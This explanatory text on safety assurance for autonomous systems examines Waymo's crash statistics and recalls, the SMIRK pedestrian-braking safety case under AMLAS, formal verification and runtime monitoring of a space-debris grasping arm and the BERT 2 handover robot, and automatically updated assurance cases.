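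A more serious objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a machine can beat the average without driving as well as a good driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from present conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Its pre-release assessments do compare its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The reply is statistically reasonable, but a comparison with the average driver doesn't show regulators whether the cars meet the standard in the British and UN rules of 2026, which is a careful and competent driver.

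Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. To address this, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re conducted with it. Compared with people driving recent models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo's cars are also sometimes empty, but Waymo notes that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags open whether or not anybody is on board. The reduction for airbags is about the same as for injuries, so empty seats cannot explain much of the reduction in injuries. Crash rates rise late at night, but the comparison still does not correct for a known difference in when the cars are driven, because the human mileage data do not include the time of day.

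Independent checks are also limited, because outsiders can recount the crashes but depend on Waymo for the mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that NHTSA designed its crash database mainly to track defects. In a comment that Waymo published with its June update, Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, praised the consistency of the results across cities and the care taken over mismatched data.

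### Old miles and new software

The mileage formula assumes a constant rate, but Waymo changes its software regularly. Waymo pools the miles of all versions, arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power and that recent miles make up most of the total. Safety researchers similarly combine data on several manufacturers' automatic brakes to estimate how well such brakes work in general. Pooling is reasonable for judging what Waymo's service has done so far, but it can be badly misleading as evidence about next month's software.

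Suppose, with invented figures, that old software versions drove 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, and that a faulty new version then drove 20 million miles at the human rate of 0.21. Together they would have 6.7 serious crashes in 270 million miles. That is 88% below the human rate, although the software now on the road would be no better than the average driver.

A new software version can accumulate some evidence quite quickly. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the zero-event formula requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which Waymo's fleet drives in less than four weeks. For deaths, the fleet would need 16 months on unchanged software. Miles driven on older versions can fill the gap only if engineers understand the software well enough to have a good reason to think that the change did not affect the behaviour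 in question. An update in the summer of 2025 showed how easily such a reason can turn out to be wrong.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

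NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it, and the cars drove on. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous. The fault appeared only when the two worked together, so the miles driven with the feature before the release did not reveal it.

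Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations when it asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children travel to and from school, according to NHTSA's correspondence with the company. By late January the count was 23, including some after the recall, Education Week (2026) reported. School Transportation News reported that more violations followed a test Waymo held with seven school buses. A remote worker was part of the failure in a case on 12 January. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is investigating, the worker answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then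 passed the bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix of 17 November 2025. The update therefore did not end the behaviour, although some of the later cases may have a different cause. The higher count does not show that the cars got worse, because the period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a violation need not lead to a citation, and the first one, in September 2025, did not.

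### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's 95% figure excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which again gives Waymo's own account, covers 3,871 vehicles. According to it, the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The new software was meant to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow the cars down in them. Freeway service resumed from 25 June.

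In November three more Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the lanes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until it demonstrates an effective remedy. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesman spoke of an "imminent hazard to public safety" and of "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo stressed that there were no injuries or collisions near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

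Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls, which followed on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, which led to a collision. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

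In the recalls involving school buses and construction zones, the car ranked a sensible aim, such as not blocking a bus or avoiding a hazard, above a rule that should have come first. A recall in May looks similar. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. Better detection alone would not fix such faults, because someone also has to decide which requirement takes priority and check that the software follows that decision.

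### How a safe record can contain broken rules

The crash statistics and the recalls do not contradict each other. A fleet's crash rate is a sum over all the situations it meets, and each situation contributes the product of three numbers:

encounters per mile × chance of a violation × chance that a violation causes a crash

Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, and one illegal pass in 10,000 seriously injures someone. Both figures are invented. If the car illegally passed every stopped bus, it would add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would double from 0.01 to 0.02, and the headline result would change from 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers to about 90% fewer. No parent would accept such a car, but the overall figure would change little.

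Evidence that a car obeys a particular rule has to come from situations the rule covers, and the zero-event formula applies to these too. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, on software whose relevant parts have not changed. Closed-course tests and simulations can supply many of these encounters if they resemble real stops closely enough. The published counts of violations in Austin don't include the total number of encounters, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate from them how often its cars obey the rule.

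The standard the cars have to meet also matters. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps estimate the added risk, but other drivers' violations don't make it legal for a Waymo car to do the same. Regulators took a similar approach. California acted without waiting for injuries on the freeway, and NHTSA asked whether the cars now stop for school buses.

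### Waymo's safety case

Waymo uses its safety case, rather than its crash figures, to argue that its cars are safe enough. The top claim of the safety case is that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides the possible hazards along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria for them and assesses the evidence before it deploys a system. It tests each new combination of software and hardware against these criteria, which cover vehicle design, driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. The safety case also includes an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate. After deployment, Waymo uses crash data to check whether the process has been giving the right results.

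In principle, this arrangement handles the problem of old miles correctly, because each release needs its own justification. But the August 2025 release presumably met the criteria and still had the school-bus fault. Field monitoring then caught some of what the assessment had missed, and did so fairly quickly, since the update began about six weeks after the first known case. Waymo released that update after what it called successful validation, but its cars continued to pass school buses.

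The top claim, that the car poses no unreasonable risk, may be part of the difficulty. A reviewer could accept it for a car that breaks the law, reasoning that passing a bus at low speed, with all sensors working and no child nearby, adds very little risk. Waymo makes a similar point in its own favour in its recall report, noting that the cars could still detect people while passing. To rule the behaviour out, the safety case would need a separate claim that the car stays stopped until the bus has switched off its lights and withdrawn its arm. The change to the prediction software would then have been a defeater for every earlier test of that claim, and a reason to repeat the tests before release.

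Under rules that California's DMV approved in 2026, a manufacturer of light vehicles has to complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and submit "a structured safety case" to get a permit, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. By the zero-event formula, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that such crashes happen less than about once in 17,000 miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is one in 265,000 miles. A newcomer without Waymo's record will therefore have to rely almost entirely on its safety case to justify that its cars are safe.

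## A pedestrian-braking system: writing requirements for a learned detector

One of the hardest parts of a self-driving vehicle's safety case is showing that the component that recognises people is safe, and few complete examples are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) provide one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, from a project of Swedish research institutes and companies. They published the safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, along with its code, test reports and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

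SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If the car is less than four seconds from hitting one, a learned detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. This detector is YOLOv5, a later relative of the network on the golf cart. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detector finds a pedestrian and the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. Otherwise it leaves the braking to the driver.

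The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### A definition nobody can write

Conventional software would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of the 360,960 pixels in each image. Nobody can write one, because people vary in size, clothing and posture, and a child 80 metres away covers only a few pixels.

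Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe supervised learning by assuming that an unknown function f gives the right label y = f(x) for every image x. Training uses labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) to find a function h that approximates f. Nobody can write f down, so engineers are in the same position as the testers of Goodloe's bird classifier.

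Developers often treat the examples themselves as the requirement. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, see the appeal of this but warn that it leaves rare events such as accidents poorly specified. Under AMLAS, a method from the University of York, engineers state how often the detector must be right, at what distances and for which people, and what the data must contain. They do not try to define a pedestrian. Engineers can check whether these requirements are met, though the requirements may not be the right ones.

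AMLAS has six stages:

| Stage | Input | Output | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component | Safety requirements for the learned component | A hazard analysis workshop |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness | A formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations |
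| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | A second inspection; automatic checks of distances, positions and colours |
| 4. Training | Development and internal test data | A trained model and a log of design decisions | Tests on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | The model and the verification data | Verification results | Tests on 208,884 images by engineers who had no part in training |
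| 6. Deployment | The model, the system requirements and a set of driving scenarios | Results for the whole system; a log of known errors | 38 simulated scenarios, repeated with small random changes |

Engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. Each stage ends with a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together these pieces form the safety case. Even for SMIRK's nearly empty road, the method required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

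### From a hazard to numbers

The hazard analysis identified two ways the detector could contribute to harm. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard when no pedestrian was in danger, which the team called ghost braking. The team judged a missed pedestrian the more severe hazard, but one the driver could control by braking. A driver cannot counteract ghost braking, which can also be fatal.

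The team broke the first hazard down in four steps:

1. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The learned component must therefore identify the pedestrian in every valid scenario when the radar puts the collision less than four seconds away.
3. It must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss the pedestrian at most once. It must also locate people to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second.
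4. The data must show people at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and from all angles, standing, walking and running, with some of them partly hidden.

For ghost braking, the limit is one false alarm per 1,000 images.

Some of these numbers follow from physics. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range, and Borg and colleagues checked the four seconds against braking distances. The 93% has a weaker basis. They took it from an example performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance. They report validating it for SMIRK through a feasibility analysis and system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of missed pedestrians.

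Such a derivation would be difficult, because a miss rate per image does not determine how many people SMIRK would fail to brake for. If the detector misses the person in 7% of images, misses are independent and one detection is enough to trigger braking, the chance of missing somebody in all ten images in a second is 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion. But a detector that always misses the same 7% of people, and never misses anyone else, has the same miss rate per image, and SMIRK would fail to brake for that 7%. The requirement on five-image sequences is a sensible attempt to exclude such a detector.

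### Test results

The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures, and each appeared in 616 scripted scenarios. The team used three figures for training and two for internal tests. It kept the other three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, for verification. Cubes and pyramids represented objects for which SMIRK should not brake.

The testers scored each detection by the overlap between two boxes, the one the detector drew and the correct one. They divided the area the boxes shared by the total area the two covered, and counted a result of at least 0.5 as a correct detection. Below that, even a box around part of a real pedestrian counted as a false alarm. The verification results were:

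| Requirement | Pedestrian detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% detected within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false alarms per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with more than one miss | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates in the first row are lower than they should be because the calculation divides by all images, including about 5,900 with no pedestrian. The complete component got 98% of the images with a pedestrian right.

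SMIRK did not meet its requirement on sequences as worded, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met all its requirements. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, and the complete component had more than one miss in 2.3%. The testers applied a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### The detector of unfamiliar inputs

The pedestrian detector alone raised too many false alarms, so SMIRK depends on its anomaly detector. This is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It learns to do this from the training pictures and is usually less accurate on pictures unlike them. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection.

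The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background hid the differences between people and simple shapes. The autoencoder worked better when given only the contents of the detected box, stretched to a standard shape. It remained unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away. Within these limits, it rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data.

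The autoencoder also rejected people, causing 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker. Each of the three pedestrian figures appeared in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in almost 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which the component met easily on average. The autoencoder was trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, which is probably why it rejected a person in work clothes. Borg and colleagues examined children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK met the limits for them, but did not do the same for the construction worker.

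These misses matter more because SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting an object after the first rejection, whatever later images show. One mistaken rejection can therefore prevent any braking for that pedestrian. This may be tolerable with an attentive driver, but a driverless car would need a different response to unfamiliar objects.

SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians whose outline touched the edge of the image, many of whom would have been stepping into view. Such pedestrians appeared in only 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affected the average. The team recorded this weakness in its log of known errors. If the requirements had set a separate limit for each important group, both findings would have counted as test failures.

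### Braking in time

To test the whole system, the team combined different pedestrians, speeds, distances and directions into 2,430 possible scenarios with pedestrians. A tool selected 25 of these that together included every pair of values at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25. It also ignored the simple shapes in all 13 scenarios that contained them.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian was only 15 metres away at the start, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Hard braking should have slowed the car considerably in the second or so before they met. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" but do not explain why. Both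 runs passed because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all four and in the four repeats with random changes. This is reassuring, but eight successes are too few to rule out a 30% failure rate at 95% confidence.

### Simulated people on a simulated road

The verification data contain 208,884 images but only three human figures. The scripts varied distance, speed and direction systematically, so the images are good evidence about those factors but weak evidence about how SMIRK would handle the range of human appearance, since it had trouble with one of the three figures.

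The simulated world also contains very little that a detector could mistake for a person. Only the clouds change in the background, and other objects appear only when a script adds them. Rejecting every cube and pyramid is therefore weak evidence that the detector would reject posters, statues or animals. The radar is also unrealistic, since all pedestrians return one signal and all shapes return another.

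Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle. AMLAS requires a claim that the test platform is representative of the operating platform. This claim is easy to support for SMIRK, which is tested and operated in the same simulator, but a carmaker would need separate evidence. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator might need its own approval process. In earlier work, Borg and others ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

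### Revisions of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK study as independent evidence of what AMLAS can and cannot do. Their 2025 version of AMLAS expands the deployment stage. Engineers now log their assumptions about the computer, sensors, software libraries and surroundings, and check these assumptions on the real platform. For example, the small computer in a car may store a network's weights less precisely than the computer that trained it, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

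The new version also requires runtime monitors throughout the system's life, with a fallback for when the component no longer meets its requirements. People also review whether the requirements themselves are still right. One such review concerned a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the tool revealed that it could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had not included.

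*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. Its test case is a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while spending as little time as possible in unsafe zones. Here engineers can state what the vehicle should achieve but not the right action at every moment.

For Paterson and colleagues, the open questions still include how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. The 93% figure that SMIRK borrowed is an example of the first problem.

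### Standards for learned components in vehicles

Two older standards cover part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a detector fails to recognise someone. The SMIRK team followed a draft of ISO 21448 alongside AMLAS.

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in production vehicles. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

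*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example of the specification, written for Britain's standards body by one of the creators of AMLAS. According to this example, developers must trace each requirement on the AI to its source and justify it, look for gaps in the data that could lead to a violation, and give every test a criterion for passing. They must also tell the people designing the rest of the vehicle about any conditions in which the AI does not meet its requirements. Under this last rule, SMIRK's team would have to report a failure to meet the 7% limit for construction workers.

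The example is a stop-sign detector, and its threshold has a clearer origin than SMIRK's. Engineers divide the number of missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles by the number of signs a car meets over that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing one sign. They then work out how many images the detector must find a sign in for the car to respond safely, and use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to decide how far away detection must begin. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. The reasoning is easy to follow, but readers cannot check the 95% because Hawkins gives no figures for acceptable misses or for signs per 1,000 miles.

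Hawkins then replaces the separate requirements on misses, false alarms and position with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This is somewhat less clear, because fewer false alarms can make up for more misses in a combined score. Engineers therefore have to show that any detector scoring at least 0.90 also meets the original requirements.

The example deals with bad weather more directly than the SMIRK case, which excluded it. The images came from German roads and included too few with heavy rain, so the developers added artificial rain, fog and glare. They then increased the haze in the test images until the detector failed. This is a more meaningful test than pointwise robustness because drivers encounter fog. The chosen detector kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but the engineers still have to establish how thick real fog would be at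 that level.

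## Space and inspection robots: combining proofs, simulation and physical tests

Researchers have compared physical and simulated versions of a robot arm that grasps space debris and of a humanoid robot that helps people assemble tables. They also used mathematical proof on parts of both systems. Both robots are among the 11 case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that brought together specialists in verification and in robotics. SMIRK's makers, by contrast, could not find out where a physical car would behave differently from their simulated one.

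### Grasping a spent rocket motor

Rocket stages and other launch products make up about 18% of the catalogued debris in orbit. One way to remove them is to send a service vehicle whose arm grips the nozzle of an old motor and pulls it in. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) describe how they verified such a system when its software was almost complete.

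The vehicle's depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces. The software removes the background, looks for smooth patches on the nozzle and chooses the best place to grip. It uses geometry and clustering, without a trained neural network.

The team wrote 20 requirements. One of them, R1.4, is that the image-processing component "shall return a filtered point cloud". To make it precise, they used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which accepts a restricted form of English. The author must name a component and the condition it has to satisfy, and may add when the requirement applies. FRET then translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true always, eventually or at some earlier time. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which looks back on this project and others, explains that the restricted English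 was closer to a formal property than ordinary English. In FRET, R1.4 requires:

length(filteredimage) ≤ length(p) & length(filteredimage) > 0

Here p is the original point cloud. The filtered cloud must contain at least one point and no more points than the original.

Translating a requirement into FRET can make it more precise, but can also change its meaning. R1.5.2 requires the software to generate "several candidate grasping points", but its FRET version only requires the number of candidates to be at least zero, so an empty list satisfies it. The zero may be deliberate, since another requirement covers images with no usable grasp, but the formula no longer requires several candidates.

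### Proof and monitoring

The next tool, Dafny, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and an automated prover tries to show that the second condition holds whenever the first does. For R1.4, Farrell and colleagues assumed that the camera's point cloud was not empty, which is a separate requirement, R1.3.2. They also had to assume that a setting used to thin out the points was positive, a condition missing from their list of requirements. With these assumptions, Dafny proved R1.4 for every possible point cloud.

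The proof covers a Dafny model of the software, not the Python program that controls the robot. The Python program calls library functions that Dafny lacks, so the team wrote simplified versions of them. One of these functions filters a point cloud by removing every point beyond a certain distance. If no points would remain, the Dafny version returns the original cloud. R1.4 then holds even though the filter should have removed every point in that cloud.

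Runtime monitors check the actual program. The team produced them with ROSMonitoring, a tool for software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which components communicate by sending messages. A monitor intercepts the messages and checks them against a formula. For R1.3.2, the formula holds as long as the point cloud has never been empty. The monitor reports "satisfied so far" after each cloud until one is empty, and from then on it reports "violated" permanently.

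Such a monitor can reveal that an assumption behind a proof is false. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes the same combination of Dafny and ROSMonitoring on a simulated rover, and notes that a monitor observes only the current run. In the debris study, the monitors read log files after each run, so they could not have stopped the arm. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers enforcement as well as monitoring, and a later section describes a robot that enforces ethical rules in this way.

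The team monitored R1.4 and seven other requirements in simulation and on hardware, and R1.4 held in both. The simulation modelled a 500 kg service vehicle and a 9 kg motor, both weightless. In the laboratory, one industrial arm carried the gripper and camera, and another held the target and moved it as if it were floating.

### Where the hardware disagreed

Two other requirements held in simulation but failed on the hardware. R2.3 required a grip of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. R1.9 required the arm to pull the motor between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but the real arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull. Farrell and colleagues changed R2.3 to a grip of 100–180 newtons and R1.9 to a minimum pull of 0.2 metres.

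It makes sense to change a requirement that the hardware cannot meet, but engineers also need evidence that the weaker version still serves its purpose. The team set the new force range by experiment, which provides relevant evidence if the experiments showed that 100 newtons holds the motor. They based the new distance on similar real cases, which are good evidence of what an arm can do but do not establish how far the motor has to move. The units of R1.9 also need checking, because the study's list of requirements gives metres and its discussion gives centimetres. Metres make more sense, but the formula contains numbers without units, so neither FRET nor the monitor could detect the difference.

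The researchers deliberately introduced one fault by reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. This test confirms that the monitors worked, but one of them measured the quantity the team had changed. The test is much weaker evidence that they would catch a fault nobody had thought of.

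The team did not prove or monitor the requirement that the target be motionless before contact. The target started at rest in both the simulation and the laboratory, so the requirement was met by design. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle in orbit would need a way to tell whether its target was moving.

### BERT 2 and the table leg

In the debris study, hardware tests led the team to correct its requirements. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) make such corrections part of their method in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They check the same requirement by formal proof, simulation and physical experiment. If the results disagree, they look for a mistake in a model of the system, in how they expressed the requirement, or in a tool, then correct it and compare the results again.

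One example is BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers required 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory and 60% for use in research.

The formal part used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. An engineer describes a system as a set of states and gives the probability of each step from one state to another. PRISM then calculates the probability that a stated property holds, taking into account every possible path through the model. Simulation covers only a sample of the possible runs, but it includes physical detail and uses the robot's real control code. Physical experiments are the most realistic and the most expensive of the three methods.

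| Method | Successful handovers at first | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Experiments with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 | Not repeated |

The simulated robot sometimes dropped the leg, which the PRISM model had not included as a possibility. The researchers therefore had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, far less often than in simulation, so they gave the simulator more realistic weights, materials and joint limits. In the later experiments with volunteers, the robot failed 12 times: it dropped the leg twice, did not sense the person's pull seven times, and did not locate the hand correctly three times.

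When the researchers put the measured sensor errors into the PRISM model, its result hardly changed. The model allowed each sensor to try again until the robot gave up after 100 seconds, but the measured error rates applied to whole handovers. They changed the model to allow one reading per sensor. They also added dropped legs and a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations. The result is then simply the product of four success rates:

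(1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) ≈ 0.880

The close agreement in the last column of the table does not independently confirm the 88%, because Webster and colleagues adjusted both models to match the 100 experiments. They summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this margin only describes how close the three figures are to one another. If the handovers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 88 successes in 100 attempts would be about 80% to 94%. That is enough to conclude that BERT 2 met the 60% requirement and failed the 95% one. It failed even though the conditions were favourable, as eight of the ten volunteers had a background in robotics and all of them practised until they had succeeded three times in a row.

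The method was more valuable for exposing faults. The control code could not handle the software crash, which never occurred in the experiments. The arm also moved too fast at the start in 63 of 500 simulated runs and 20 of 98 physical ones.

One disagreement came from the wording of a requirement. BERT 2 is supposed to hand over the leg if the person is ready. It always did so in simulation, but in only about 90% of the experiments. The simulator's monitor counted a person as ready when the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure. In the experiments, people judged readiness by watching.

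The same definition undermines the evidence for a requirement that matters more for safety, that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person is not ready. The experiments did not test this, because every volunteer was ready. The simulation recorded 53 cases, all passes, but the simulated person was also always ready, and 53 is exactly the number of times the simulated sensors failed to recognise this. PRISM gave a probability of 100%, but its model assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that the sensors never reported readiness by mistake, so neither method examined a person who was not ready.

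*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* treats combining results from different techniques as an open problem, and raises the question of whether engineers can be sure that the techniques are verifying the same property. The BERT 2 case suggests that engineers need to compare the definitions and assumptions behind the results as well as the numbers.

### An argument that updates itself

Even good evidence goes out of date when engineers change the system, as Waymo's software update of August 2025 showed. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) try to keep an assurance case consistent with its evidence automatically. Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot must stay out of forbidden zones, slow down when radiation reaches a warning level and stop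 when it reaches a critical level.

One of the properties they check with PRISM is:

P=? [F loc = 5]

F means "eventually", and location 5 stands for a forbidden zone, so PRISM calculates the probability that the robot ever enters one. The model gives each move a 1% chance of ending there. If entering a forbidden zone were the only way a four-move mission could end early, the probability would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. PRISM also accounts for missions that end early for other reasons, such as critical radiation.

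The researchers wrote a program called PRISM2GSN that turns PRISM's verification results into an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the program runs PRISM, reads the results and rewrites the argument. The top goal is that the system satisfies the verified properties. Below it is a goal for each property, with the formula and PRISM's result attached. Engineers therefore don't have to copy results by hand, which prevents them from leaving an old result in the argument by oversight. But an engineer who changes only the model has to save the property file again to update the argument.

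The argument can be updated without anyone judging afresh whether the robot is safe. Suppose new measurements raised the risk per move from 1% to 5%. At the next update, the figure in the argument would rise from 3.9% to about 18.5%. The property specifies a probability to calculate but sets no limit on it, so neither figure violates it. Somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable in a nuclear store, and whether the estimate for each move is realistic.

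Someone also has to check that the formulas express the intended properties. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Its formula is P>=1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means the slower mode. But this formula requires the robot to encounter such radiation and slow down on practically every mission. Only 8% of the model's readings are at the warning level, so most missions never encounter it, and the property would fail even if the controller worked perfectly. The formula should instead require the robot to switch to the slower mode whenever a warning-level reading occurs. Regenerating the argument would reproduce the mismatch.

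Abeywickrama and colleagues want to reserve manual work for high-stakes claims and automate the rest. So far they have built only the pre-deployment part of their framework and tried it on an illustrative scenario without a physical robot. They checked the controller's logic with another tool, RoboChart, and linked those results to the argument by hand. They also manually inserted the markers meant to connect claims to future runtime monitors. They showed that the automatic update is feasible but did not measure whether the method saves time or helps reviewers find mistakes.

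### Better verification or a replacement for it

These researchers mostly want to improve verification, not replace it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* calls for a "step change" in how engineers understand and apply verification techniques. An earlier British white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), presents its advice as an addition to existing standards. It recommends the corroborative method, with the strongest techniques reserved for the most critical components. It also recommends runtime checks to catch differences between design assumptions and reality. Leahy and colleagues want new counterparts to familiar practices. For example, engineers already measure how much of a program's code their tests have exercised, but they have no equivalent measure for the models of the world that an autonomous system uses to make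 decisions.

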